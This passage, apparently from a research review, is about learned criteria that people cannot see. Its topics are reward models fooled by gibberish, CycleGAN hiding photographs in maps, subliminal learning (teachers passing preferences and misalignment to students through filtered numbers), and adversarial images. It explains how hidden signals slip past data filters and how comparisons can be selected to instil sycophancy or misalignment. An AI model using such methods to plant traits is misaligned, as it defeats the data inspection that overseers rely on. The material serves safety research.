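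Other evidence suggests that preferences can be predicted mostly from cues people can notice. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, used sparse autoencoders to look for features that predict choices in seven sets of preference data. A small number of features that people could describe in words accounted for most of the signal. In an earlier version, five to ten plain-language concepts, such as using headers and several paragraphs, accounted for much of it. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the reward models' preferences persisted after a language model reworded the answers in the test set.

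Cues that people cannot perceive may still make a smaller contribution. A method that looks for describable features will miss the others, and a language model's paraphrase has its own style. Researchers have also built artificial cases. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), a judge model told to love an animal shifted another model's preferences just by choosing between lists of numbers. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, got small shifts from a judge's scores. But there is little evidence that reward models trained on ordinary human choices depend on imperceptible cues.

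### Searching for a high score

Ordinary test answers do not show what a reward model would score highest, because few of them are extreme. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, searched for text that a top-ranked reward model would score highly and found nonsense that averaged 43.8, compared with 17.5 for good answers from GPT-5. Random text scored −3.4, so the model was responding to something specific in the nonsense. People can see that the text is meaningless, but they cannot see why it scores so highly. Nobody has shown that whatever raises the score also predicts human preferences in ordinary text, so it may be a flaw in one network rather than a useful feature.

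Image generators offer a closer parallel to the faint patterns in photographs. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that training them on learned rewards led to unrealistic details that still scored well. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, attribute this to directions in which a small change to the pixels raises the reward sharply without improving the picture. They measured sharpness as

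average of [ r(x) − min over small ε of r(x + ε) ]

which is how far a small, chosen change to image x can lower its reward. They tracked this number while training the image generator Stable Diffusion on one reward model. As sharpness rose, the images tended to score worse on two other models of human preference, with correlations of −0.80 and −0.67.

Both quantities changed during the same training run, so the correlations do not prove that sharpness caused the decline. The two other models are also only stand-ins for people. The remedy Kim and Sim tested provides stronger support. When they trained the generator to score well even after a damaging change to each image, its scores on the other models also improved.

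### Photographs hidden in maps

The clearest case of a system optimising through a channel that people cannot see comes from CycleGAN, a method for translating between two kinds of image without matched examples. It does not involve a reward model. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps.

One network, F, turns a photograph x into a map, and another, G, turns the map back into a photograph. Training requires the maps to look real to a third network, and it also requires

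‖G(F(x)) − x‖

to be small, so that the reconstruction matches the original. The designers hoped that this would force the map to show what was in the photograph. But a map leaves out the colour of roofs and the position of most trees, so many different photographs correspond to the same map. No ordinary map could meet the requirement.

The first sign of a problem was that the reconstructions included details not visible in the maps. One photograph showed a pattern of black dots on a white roof. The generated map showed the roof as solid grey, but the reconstruction had every dot in place. When Chu and colleagues amplified the map's local contrast, they found fine variation in areas that had looked blank. A real map treated in the same way had no such variation.

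To test whether the reconstruction depended on this variation, they added random noise, z, to the map and measured how much the output changed:

V = average of ‖G(F(x) + z) − G(F(x))‖

V came close to its maximum once the noise had a standard deviation of 3/256, or about three of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file, which is too faint for people to notice. Smoother noise that varied gradually across the picture had little effect. Saving the map as a JPEG, a format that discards some fine detail, also destroyed the reconstruction. Most of the information about the photograph was therefore in the map's faint, fine-grained variation.

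Chu and colleagues also showed that the hidden signal worked like an adversarial example. For almost any map, they could find an imperceptible change that made G produce a photograph of their choice. The required change shrank as training went on, so G was becoming more sensitive to such signals while F was learning to produce them.

The faint patterns in CIFAR-10 were already in the photographs, but CycleGAN's two networks created their pattern together because it lowered their loss. CycleGAN does not act in the world, so this is a learned criterion, not a goal. It also met its stated requirement, which did not specify how the map should carry the information. Raters comparing the maps and reconstructions by eye would have had no reason to mark them down. As a possible remedy, Chu and colleagues suggest giving the map a fourth channel in which F could store the extra details openly.

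## Language models that acquire traits from meaningless-looking data

Like CycleGAN's networks, language models can pass on information that people cannot see in the data. A model can pass on a trait, such as a preference, through data that look meaningless, although nobody trains it to do so. This matters because developers often train one model on text from another.

Cloud, Le and colleagues call the effect subliminal learning (*Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, *Nature*, 2026). A "teacher" model with some trait writes text unrelated to that trait. The researchers filter the text, train a "student" model on it, and check whether the student has acquired the trait.

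### A preference for owls

In the main experiment, teacher and student both started as GPT-4.1 nano, a small language model from OpenAI. The researchers used a system prompt (standing instructions given before a conversation) to tell the teacher that it loved owls. They then asked it to continue lists of numbers and collected 30,000 replies. They discarded every reply that broke the required format, so only digits, spaces and basic punctuation remained. Finally, they fine-tuned (further trained) the student on 10,000 of the remaining replies, without the system prompt.

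When asked for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings, GPT-4.1 nano named the owl 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% afterwards. The researchers repeated the experiment with four other animals and five trees, and all ten students named their teacher's favourite more often after training.

Two controls show that the teacher's preference mattered. Students trained on numbers from a teacher without the system prompt showed no comparable shift. Students trained on numbers from teachers that preferred other animals did not name the target animal more often than before, and in many cases named it less often.

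The system prompt also told the teacher to imbue its answers with its love of the animal, which might have led it to encode the preference in the numbers. But the effect also appeared when the teacher got its preference from fine-tuning instead of a system prompt. Shuffling the numbers greatly weakened the effect, so their order carries much of the signal.

### Misaligned answers

Cloud and colleagues also tested a more worrying trait, the tendency to give harmful answers. Earlier research had found that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it give such answers on unrelated subjects, a result known as emergent misalignment. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code to create a teacher with this trait, then had it write number sequences. They removed any reply containing one of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 on the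 rest.

The researchers then asked the student eight neutral questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had another language model judge the answers. In a second version, the teacher wrote out its reasoning on school mathematics problems. They kept only solutions that reached the correct answer and that a judge model rated harmless.

| Student's training data | Misaligned answers |
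|---|---|
| None (the original GPT-4.1) | 0% |
| Numbers from the misaligned teacher | almost 10% |
| Numbers from aligned teachers | under 1% |
| Mathematical reasoning from the misaligned teacher | about 8% |
| Mathematical reasoning from aligned teachers | under 1% |

Some answers recommended murder or endorsed eliminating humanity, although nothing in the training data resembled this. One aligned teacher had learned from secure code. The other had learned from the same insecure code as the misaligned teacher, but the requests in its training data explicitly asked for insecure code for educational purposes. The difference between the students therefore depends on whether the teacher was misaligned, not just on whether it had learned to write insecure code.

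The rates may overstate how often the students would misbehave in ordinary use, because the researchers added instructions that made the test questions resemble the training data. They found that these instructions increased the effect.

### Looking for the trait in the data

Neither people nor models could reliably detect the traits in the data. The researchers read the most frequent number sequences and saw no sign of the teacher's preference. They also inspected math solutions that had barely passed the filter and found nothing that suggested misalignment. When they asked a language model to identify the trait behind a set of numbers, it did no better than chance.

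Cloud and colleagues also put the training examples into GPT-4.1 nano's prompt, in one test the whole dataset, and then asked for its favourite animal. Its answers did not reliably shift towards the teacher's choice, although fine-tuning on the same examples had changed them. In their first summary of the work, *Subliminal Learning* (2025), they warned that filtering may not be enough, even in principle, because the signal seems to lie in subtle statistical patterns.

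### Why shared starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues prove that we should expect some transfer when teacher and student start from the same weights. Suppose the teacher changes its weights by a small step ε·Δ_T, where Δ_T is the direction that most quickly lowers some loss L_T. For example, L_T might be high when the model fails to name owls. The student then takes one gradient step towards copying the teacher's outputs on unrelated inputs, such as requests for numbers.

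The argument is short for a model with a single output and squared error as its loss. Let g(x) be the gradient of the output on input x with respect to the weights. The teacher's small step changes its output on x by about ε·(g(x)·Δ_T). To copy that change, the student moves in the direction

Δ_S ≈ 2ε · E[ (g(x)·Δ_T) · g(x) ]

where E is the average over the unrelated inputs. The overlap between the two directions is therefore

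Δ_S · Δ_T ≈ 2ε · E[ (g(x)·Δ_T)² ]

A square cannot be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's change. If the overlap is positive, a small enough step also lowers L_T for the student, even though the student never received the data used to compute that loss.

Suppose a model has two weights and the teacher's direction, Δ_T, is (3, 1). Let g be (1, −1) for a request for numbers. Then g·Δ_T is 3 − 1 = 2, and the student moves in proportion to 2 × (1, −1) = (2, −2). The second weight moves the wrong way, but the overlap with the teacher's direction is 2 × 3 − 2 × 1 = 4, so on balance the student moves towards the teacher. If g were (1, −3), the teacher's output would not change and the student would learn nothing from it.

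The full theorem covers any number of outputs and the usual loss for language models. It assumes that teacher and student share their starting weights, that each takes one small gradient step, and that the student copies the teacher's full outputs. The experiments depart from these assumptions because the students took many steps and learned from a filtered sample of the teacher's text, and a teacher with a system prompt has not changed its weights. The theorem also gives only the direction of the student's movement, so it cannot predict that a preference for owls will rise to 60%.

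If the starting weights differ, the student's first training step mostly moves it toward how the teacher behaved before the teacher acquired the trait. The trait adds only a small correction to that step, and the proof no longer guarantees that the correction moves the student toward the trait.

A test on networks that read handwritten digits supports the theory. Cloud and colleagues gave a network ten outputs for the digits and some extra outputs with no meaning. They trained one copy, the teacher, on digits using only the ten digit outputs. They then trained another copy of the original untrained network, the student, to match only the teacher's extra outputs on pictures of random noise. With enough extra outputs, the student read digits almost as accurately as the teacher, without having seen a digit or a digit label. A student with different starting weights did not learn to read digits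 unless it had first learned to imitate the untrained teacher, and even then it learned less.

### Transfer between different models

Language models show the same dependence on a shared origin. The researchers tried every pairing of GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4o, testing only preferences for animals that both models in a pair could transmit to copies of themselves. Preferences passed reliably between copies of the same model. Among different models, they passed only between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly share their starting weights. Preferences also mostly failed to pass between GPT-4.1 nano and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B.

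This is some of the best evidence that the numbers contain no subtle reference to owls, since an unrelated model should also be able to learn from such a reference. But the effect is inconsistent even between copies of the same model. With Qwen as both teacher and student, preferences for a few animals, such as cats and penguins, transferred strongly, while most transferred weakly or not at all.

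### What carries the signal?

An early proposal was that some number tokens are tied to animal tokens inside the model, so making "owl" more likely also makes a number such as 087 more likely. Simon Schrodi and colleagues later found that transfer still occurred when such tokens were removed. They traced most of it to "divergence tokens", the rare places where teachers with different preferences would write different digits.

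Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the signal leads the student to learn a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that shifts a model's behaviour when added to its internal activity. They found that fine-tuning changed the student's average activity in a direction similar to the change the system prompt caused in the teacher's.

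When they then removed the vector from the teacher's activity but left the system prompt in place, the teacher's numbers transmitted almost none of the preference. When they added the vector to a model without the prompt, its numbers transmitted the preference. Undoing the student's change along its own vector removed more than half of its new preference.

On this account, adding a vector for "loves cats" makes the model talk about cats and slightly changes which numbers it writes. Filtering removes the mentions of cats from the data but leaves the changes in the numbers. The student can reproduce those changes by learning the vector, which also gives it the preference for cats. Other models represent cats in other directions, so the same numbers do not lead them to the same vector. The account also helps predict which preferences transfer. For four animals, including rabbits and frogs, adding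 the vector to Qwen never made it name the animal, and preferences for these animals did not transfer.

The account is incomplete. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that students can also acquire capabilities that no system prompt reproduces. On one such task, predicting outputs for numerical inputs, a steering vector trained directly on the task did about as well as the subliminal student on whole numbers but worse on the values between them.

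### Is it an artefact of LoRA?

Most experiments on open models have used LoRA, a cheap method of fine-tuning. LoRA leaves each original weight matrix W₀ unchanged and adds a correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r) · B·A

Here A and B are small trainable matrices, α sets the size of the correction, and the rank r limits how complicated it can be. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the rank while training Qwen on numbers. The percentages below show how often the student named its teacher's favourite animal.

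| Animal | Before training | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 128 | Rank 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 9.5% | 10.7% | 39.0% | 12.3% | 1.4% | 1.8% |
| Wolf | 8.9% | 1.0% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 37.1% | 10.3% |
| Eagle | 4.7% | 16.6% | 22.8% | 21.1% | 71.9% | 6.5% |

In each case the effect peaked at a middle rank and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. Blank and colleagues also found no effect when they trained all the weights.

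The effect also depended on the system prompt. The rank-32 student named the wolf 50.4% of the time with the system prompt used in training, but only 12.9% of the time without one. Turning on the LoRA correction only at the word "Qwen" in that prompt restored most of the effect. The student had learned to show the preference in a particular context, so a test in another context could miss it.

These results show that the effect is fragile, but calling it an artefact is too strong. Nief and colleagues could not study OpenAI's fine-tuning method, which is secret and has produced the most consistent results. The digit networks also showed the effect without LoRA. More importantly, the comparison used the same learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, for every rank. When later experiments tuned the learning rate separately, low ranks also acquired the trait. High ranks and full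 fine-tuning did too, but they needed many more examples, up to a million for full fine-tuning. The choice of method therefore affects how much data the student needs, and small experiments with full fine-tuning can wrongly suggest that there is no risk.

### Recovering the teacher's instructions

The failure of people and models to read the trait does not mean that nobody can recover it. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, keep the original model's weights fixed and ask which system prompt s would best predict the teacher's replies. If the teacher's real prompt was s*, the average loss is

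L(s) = constant + E[ KL( p(reply | x, s*) ‖ p(reply | x, s) ) ]

KL measures how much two probability distributions differ, and it is zero only when they are identical. The loss is therefore lowest at the teacher's own prompt. Under mild conditions no other prompt gives an equally low loss, so with unlimited data one could identify the prompt from the numbers.

Because nobody can test every possible prompt, Hu and colleagues put a list of vectors in place of the system prompt and adjust the vectors until the model predicts the numbers well. They then ask the model to put this artificial prompt into words, and build a text from the sentences that best predict the data. The resulting text named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs, while a search in which GPT-5.4-mini read examples and proposed prompts named it in none.

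The method also worked on numbers from Llama models, although students based on Llama changed little after ordinary LoRA training. They did acquire the preference when the researchers trained only the table that turns tokens into vectors. A student that shows no trait is therefore poor evidence that the data are free of it.

### Signals that cross between model families

Some hidden effects do reach unrelated models. Hu and colleagues tested a selection method from *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, which works on existing comparisons between a chosen and a rejected response. It gives each comparison the score

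[ log p(chosen | s*) − log p(rejected | s*) ] − [ log p(chosen) − log p(rejected) ]

where s* is a system prompt that describes a trait, such as flattering the user. The score is high if the prompt makes the teacher favour the chosen response more strongly. The method writes no new text and only selects the comparisons with the highest scores.

Hu and colleagues used a small OLMo model to select 25,000 of 740,000 comparisons, once for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and once for misalignment. They trained that model and four unrelated ones on the selected comparisons. All five showed more of the intended trait than they did after training on a random selection, although the selected comparisons appear unrelated to the prompt.

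*Subliminal Learning Across Models* also reports transferring positive sentiment, for example about New York City, between model families through normal-looking text. A comment on that post suggests this is a subtler form of ordinary generalisation, and more predictable than the original effect. That is plausible, because ordinary text can express an attitude in many small ways that any language model can detect, while bare numbers offer far less room for this.

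### How the signals compare with image features

Cloud and colleagues themselves contrast their results with non-robust image features, which transfer between unmatched models.

| | Faint patterns in photographs | Signals in a teacher's numbers |
|---|---|---|
| How the training data look | Ordinary, or mislabelled in the relabelling experiments | Meaningless |
| Where the signal comes from | The photographed objects and scenes | One model's weights and instructions |
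| What it predicts | The correct label on natural photographs | What that model would write next |
| What the learner acquires | The ability to classify new photographs | A trait that shows up on unrelated questions |
| Which learners acquire it | Many network designs trained on labels | Mostly models with the same or closely matched starting weights |

In both cases, a model learns something specific that a person looking at the data would not expect it to learn. But a faint pattern that goes with cats is a real feature of cat photographs, while numbers have no such connection with owls in the world. In this respect, the signals in the numbers are closer to perturbations that exploit one network's flaws.

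The selected comparisons fall between the two cases. Like photographs, they existed before anyone looked for the signal, and several kinds of model can learn from them. But someone had to choose them with a particular trait in mind, so they are not evidence that an ordinary collection would teach it.

### What inspecting the data can establish

A designer who reads the owl numbers would conclude that they teach a model to continue lists of numbers. Many models would fit them equally well, including one that writes the same numbers and prefers pandas. Blank and colleagues trained students with a simpler optimiser (an optimiser is the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes). These students fitted the numbers about as well but did not acquire the preference for owls. Nief and colleagues did get the effect with a similar optimiser, so the optimiser alone does not determine the outcome.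 Students with and without the trait can therefore fit the same numbers, and the starting weights and training method help determine which kind training produces.

Reading more examples would not resolve this. According to lecture slides from MIT (2026), most methods for interpreting data examine individual datapoints, but a dataset's effect may not be observable in any of them. The designer also needs to know which model wrote the data, what traits it had at the time, and whether it shares starting weights with the model in training. Using an unrelated model to write the data should block most signals like the owl signal, but would not stop effects that cross between model families.

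Searching for a hidden prompt is a more direct check, and it does not require the designer to guess the trait. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) notes that several existing ways of preventing transfer do require that guess. For example, one method adds the trait-producing prompt to the training examples. However, Hu and colleagues' search was much less reliable when the teacher's trait came from a steering vector instead of a prompt. It can also describe only what a prompt can express, so it might miss the capabilities in *Beyond Owls*.

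Even after a successful search, the designer would not know exactly what the student will learn. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 favourite colours and found that students sometimes moved more towards a related colour than towards the teacher's favourite. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) adds that experiments with owl-loving teachers cannot show whether the student acquired the preference or only the concept of an owl. A student that thinks of owls more readily might name them as its favourite without having any goal that involves them. To distinguish these cases, researchers would have to use teachers that dislike owls as well as teachers that love them, and give the students tasks in which the two preferences could lead to different behaviour.

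## What people can see, and what robust training removes

Cloud and colleagues saw no trace of owls when they read the numbers their teacher models generated. It is less safe to assume that people miss what a network responds to in photographs, because human vision also depends on details that nobody consciously notices. Researchers have tested this by showing people images altered to fool networks. Whether people can see a cue matters for learned goals, because a designer who can see it can think of ruling it out.

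### A brief look at an altered picture

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed 38 people pictures for 63 or 71 milliseconds each. Flickering patterns immediately followed each picture to cut the viewing short. The participants then pressed a button for one of two classes, such as "cat" or "dog".

To find image changes that might also affect people, the researchers attacked ten networks at once and added a layer that blurs the picture much as the eye blurs peripheral vision. They changed pixel values by up to 32/255, four times the usual limit. People could see the changes, but with unlimited time they generally still named the original object.

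As a control, the researchers turned the same changes upside down before adding them to the pictures. This keeps the size of the changes the same but removes nearly all of their effect on networks. Of the 35 people who judged cats and dogs, 29 were less accurate on the altered pictures than on clean ones, and 22 were less accurate on them than on the flipped controls. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), which appears to analyse the same data, estimates that the error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher on the altered pictures than on the controls.

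Some of those errors may have happened because the changes hid part of the animal. Even with unlimited time, 50 other people got 13.5% of the altered cat and dog pictures wrong, compared with 8.9% of the controls. Elsayed and colleagues therefore ran another test in which neither answer was correct. For example, they might alter a picture of an aeroplane towards "dog" and ask whether it showed a cat or a dog. People chose the attack's target class more than half the time, which hidden detail alone cannot explain. The effect was clear only when they answered quickly.

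### Subtle changes and unlimited time

Veerabadran and colleagues then tested smaller changes, with no limit on viewing time. In one experiment, 389 people saw two nearly identical versions of the same photograph side by side. The researchers had altered one version towards, say, "cat" and the other towards "truck", although the photograph showed neither. They asked people which version looked more like a cat, or more like a truck.

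When images were changed by at most 2 brightness levels out of 256, people's choices matched the attack's prediction 52% of the time. The choices of a network not used to make the changes matched it 85.3% of the time. Across changes of 2 to 16 levels, people averaged about 5 to 7 percentage points above the 50% expected from guessing.

To see how small an effect 52% is, suppose a person detects the difference on a fraction s of trials and guesses on the rest. The person then agrees with the attack on a fraction

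s + (1 − s)/2 = (1 + s)/2

of trials. A score of 52% corresponds to s = 4%, or one trial in 25, and the network's 85.3% corresponds to about 71%. If every judgement were independent and equally reliable, it would take about 1,700 of them for a majority vote to be right 95% of the time. One designer looking through a dataset would learn almost nothing this way.

The question also told people what to look for and made them choose. When Veerabadran and colleagues asked people only to classify single altered pictures, the participants made few mistakes, even with changes of 16 levels. The experiments show that faint patterns slightly influence human vision, but not that people can notice these patterns in ordinary viewing, let alone describe them.

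A reward model learns from many thousands of human choices, so it could in principle pick up an influence this weak, even though no rater knew they had the preference. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 52% preference corresponds to a score difference of ln(0.52/0.48) = 0.08. But the participants compared two versions of one photograph, and visible differences between ordinary images would usually matter far more.

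### Guessing a machine's answer

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, report much stronger agreement between people and networks. They told participants that a machine had labelled some images and asked them to guess the labels. Many of the images were artificial patterns that a network confidently classified as objects, such as an orange-yellow blob it labelled a "bagel". When people chose between the network's label and a random alternative, they picked the network's label 74% of the time.

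In most of their experiments, Zhou and Firestone reported the percentage of participants who did better than chance, which was often close to 90%. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, calculated the average agreement from the same data.

| Images | Options | Chance | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial patterns, random alternative | 2 | 50% | 74.2% |
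| Artificial patterns, network's second choice as the alternative | 2 | 50% | 61.6% |
| Artificial patterns | 48 | 2.1% | 10.1% |
| Images resembling television static | 8 | 12.5% | 29.0% |
| Altered handwritten digits | 9 | 11.1% | 16.0% |
| Photographs with a small altered patch | 2 | 50% | 73.5% |
| Objects with an altered surface texture | 2 | 50% | 59.6% |

With 48 options, 88% of participants counted as agreeing with the network, but about 45% would have counted if they had guessed without seeing the images. None of the 335 people who took either version of the 48-option test agreed with the network on as many as half the images.

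Dujmović and colleagues also tested whether people were making educated guesses from colours and simple shapes. For an image with a bright orange curve, which the network called a volcano, they replaced the random alternative labels with "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which could also explain the curve. Across ten such images, people's agreement with the network fell from 49.8% to 28.5%, where chance was 25%. Agreement was at chance for new static-like images they generated by following a network's gradient.

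Zhou and Firestone distinguish between looking like something and looking to be it. People can see that a cloud looks like a dog without taking it for one, but a classifier can only answer with a label, which cannot express this difference. Participants often found a resemblance once they knew the possible labels, which is easier than finding it unprompted. Zhou and Firestone also doubt that anyone could see a gibbon in the altered panda, and suggest that the limits of the eye may explain this better than any difference in how people and networks recognise objects.

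The cause makes little difference to a designer, because the cue is hidden either way. But Dujmović and colleagues point out that networks also respond to things people can see and choose to ignore, which a designer looking only for invisible cues would miss. For example, changing an object's colours or turning it to an unusual angle can make a network misclassify it.

### How much do ordinary photographs depend on unseen cues?

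A network might respond when someone alters a faint pattern, yet rarely depend on that pattern to classify unaltered pictures. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, looked for evidence of such dependence by comparing a standard ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on the 50,000 unaltered ImageNet validation photographs.

| | Robust network right | Robust network wrong |
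|---|---|---|
| Standard network right | 66.14% | 10.00% |
| Standard network wrong | 4.28% | 19.57% |

They interpret the 10.00% as photographs that the standard network got right by using non-robust features, and the 4.28% as photographs on which such features misled it. They call the misleading features "natural jammers".

To test this, they removed fine detail from the photographs and ran the standard network again. Its accuracy fell from 100% to 23.7% on the photographs that only the standard network had got right. A milder filter raised its accuracy from 0% to 31.8% on the photographs that only the robust network had got right, and lowered it only to 85.1% on those that both had got right.

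These results fit the interpretation, but part of the pattern comes from how the groups were chosen, because accuracy can only fall in a group that starts at 100% and rise in one that starts at 0%. If many of these photographs were borderline cases, almost any disturbance would change some of the answers. Trimming 2% from the edges of the pictures changed enough answers to remove 738 of the 2,140 photographs from the robust-only group and add 873 new ones.

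Zhang and colleagues also transplanted fine detail from robust-only photographs onto photographs that both networks had classified correctly. The standard network gave the altered photographs the same wrong label it had given the source photographs only 0.17% of the time. They conclude that the detail misleads the network only in combination with the rest of its original photograph. That may be right, but the same result would be expected if the network had only narrowly favored the wrong labels in the first place. In either case, the detail doesn't act as a sign of the wrong class that transfers between photographs.

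Some of the disagreement between the standard and robust networks seems to be ordinary variation between training runs, which is another reason to treat it as indirect evidence. Standard ResNet-50s that D'Amour and colleagues trained with different seeds disagreed on 16% of ordinary test photographs, though that figure isn't directly comparable because it includes cases where both networks were wrong. The split also depends on the robust network used. Across 17 robust networks, the standard-only share ranged from 7.61% to 21.00% and the robust-only share from 3.14% to 5.28%. Networks of different designs mostly had different photographs in their robust-only groups.

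Subtracting 4.28% from 10.00% gives the standard network's lead in accuracy, 5.72 points. This is a reasonable estimate of what the network gained overall from whatever adversarial training removed, including faint patterns. But the network could use such patterns on a larger share of images. For example, the earlier classifier that combined a cat's shape with a faint pattern would classify an ordinary cat correctly, and so would a classifier that used only the shape. The comparison would count that photograph as one both got right, even though the pattern contributed to one of the answers.

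Tests that try to separate robust from non-robust features suggest that many photographs contain enough of either kind to identify the object. A standard network trained by Springer and colleagues classified 94.1% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly. On test photographs rebuilt from the features of robust networks, it scored between 56.3% and 79.9%, depending on how robust those networks were. Another network, which had learned from altered pictures with random labels and so mainly from non-robust features, scored 46.8% on the ordinary photographs. Neither test separates the features completely, but the scores are far above the 10% expected from guessing.

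### The state of robust training

Bunzel lists the best results for adversarially trained networks on a public leaderboard as of July 2026, though none of its models is newer than 2024.

| Photographs | Limit on the change | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Best standard model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L2 distance 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per number | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.50% |
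| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 per number | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 per number | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.00% |

CIFAR-100 contains small photographs like those in CIFAR-10, but divided into 100 classes. Even the best robust network for it misclassifies more than half the pictures under attack. Robust networks therefore depend less on features that small changes can reverse, but still use them to some extent.

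Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested whether larger networks and more data would close the gap with human performance on CIFAR-10. They trained networks of many sizes, using up to hundreds of millions of artificial images, and fitted curves to the results. Their best network classified 73.71% of images correctly under attack. They predicted from the curves that accuracy under attack would level off near 90%, and that reaching human performance with existing methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. They estimated that 25,000 of the leading chips of the time would need about 3,000 years.

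To find out why the curves levelled off below 100%, three members of the team looked at the 2,629 altered pictures that had fooled their best network. On average they named the original class about 64% of the time, and each did considerably better on the unaltered versions. If people got all the other test pictures right, their accuracy on the whole attacked set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

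The team judged 727 of the pictures invalid because they no longer clearly showed the original object. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. A change of up to 8/255 had made a picture of one thing look like a picture of another. Without the invalid pictures, the network's score rises to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%.

The estimate of 90.46% is rough, because three raters from the research team are a small, unrepresentative sample and the attack targeted the network rather than the raters. The estimate's match with the curves could be partly luck. The invalid pictures are firmer evidence, because anyone can look at them.

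An attack on a standard network can succeed by changing details that people cannot see, but an attack on a network made highly robust by adversarial training often has to change something visible. Bartoldson and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Guy Gaziv and colleagues in which images made to attack robust networks fooled people more easily than images made to attack standard ones. Springer and colleagues found that attacks made on robust networks also transfer better to other networks. These results are good evidence that adversarial training moves a network towards features that people and other networks share.

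### What adversarial training leaves in place

That shift depends on which changes the designer includes. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020), a review of the field, notes that most researchers use simple limits on the size of a change, such as 8/255 per number. Others have tried measuring how perceptible a change is, which is closer to what a designer cares about.

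A simple limit matches human vision poorly. It includes some changes that people notice, such as those that produced the 727 invalid pictures. It also excludes changes that people overlook or consider unimportant, which is why the planted single pixel survived adversarial training and the maze agents' colour-channel cue probably would too. Adversarial training also does not shift an object's pose unless the designer adds such shifts to the allowed changes. It therefore removes many of the unseen cues that small pixel changes can erase, but may leave other kinds untouched.

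Filtering out fine detail has a similar limitation. It removes only the cues that depend on that detail, and the signs of race in chest X-rays partly survived heavy blurring. It also makes a network misclassify some photographs that it would otherwise classify correctly.

A designer cannot always remove a non-robust feature without affecting a robust one, because some non-robust features may be small parts of something people recognise, such as a dog's nose. Springer and colleagues call such features entangled with robust ones.

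Suppose a network recognises a dog's head by adding up the scores of five parts, including the nose. Each part scores +1 if it looks like a dog's and −1 if it does not. An attacker who can reverse any two scores can reverse the nose's, so the nose alone is a non-robust feature. But reversing two scores only lowers a real dog's total from 5 to 1, so the network still recognises the head. The head is therefore a robust feature made entirely of non-robust ones, and deleting every feature that an attacker can reverse would delete it too.

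Adversarial training can keep the sum while making the network less dependent on any one part. The network would then lose accuracy on photographs that show only the nose, even though a person would consider the nose good evidence of a dog. So some of the accuracy that a robust network loses comes from cues that people also recognize. It is still uncertain how common entangled features are in real networks.

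### Training on human judgements of similarity

A developer could use people's judgements to determine which changes should not matter, instead of specifying them directly. One method is to show people three photographs, ask which is the odd one out, and train a network to give the other two more similar internal descriptions.

This should lead a network to represent things that people see, but it won't necessarily make the network rely less on things they don't. Suppose the photographs show two cats and a truck. People will choose the truck, and so will a network that compares visible shapes. A network that compares faint patterns will also choose the truck if both cats have the pattern and the truck does not. The judgements fit both networks equally well, just as the comparisons of robot clips fitted both the stain reward and the motor-speed reward.

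To tell whether a network follows the faint pattern, the developer would need a picture of a cat with that pattern altered towards "truck". People would still group it with other cats, but a network that followed the pattern would not. Adversarial training produces such pictures automatically, so combining it with human judgements could work better than using human judgements of ordinary photographs alone. The combination would still cover only the kinds of alteration the developer had thought to make.

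Similarity judgements may be more useful for checking a network than for removing the cues people cannot see. Veerabadran and colleagues suggest measuring how closely a network's vision matches people's by how susceptible people are to its adversarial changes. They compared a convolutional network, which builds on small neighbouring areas of a picture, with a self-attention network, which can compare distant parts directly. The self-attention network relied more on shape, choosing it over texture in 46.9% of cases where the two conflicted, against 41.7% for the convolutional network. When both networks altered a picture towards the same class, people more often said the self-attention network's version looked like that class, because its changes followed the edges of objects more closely and gave people more to see.

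## Arguments over what unseen features imply for learned goals

Training a network to see more as people do removes some unseen cues and leaves others. How much the remaining ones should worry a designer depends on an argument with four steps:

1. Ordinary data contain useful features that people do not perceive.
2. Standard training does not avoid those features.
3. The consistent set therefore contains criteria that no designer would think to list.
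4. Designers vary only what they notice, so the data they add to rule out wrong criteria may leave these ones in place.

If an agent learns one of these criteria, it has a goal its designers did not intend and do not know how to test for.

### Where the argument is strong and where it is weak

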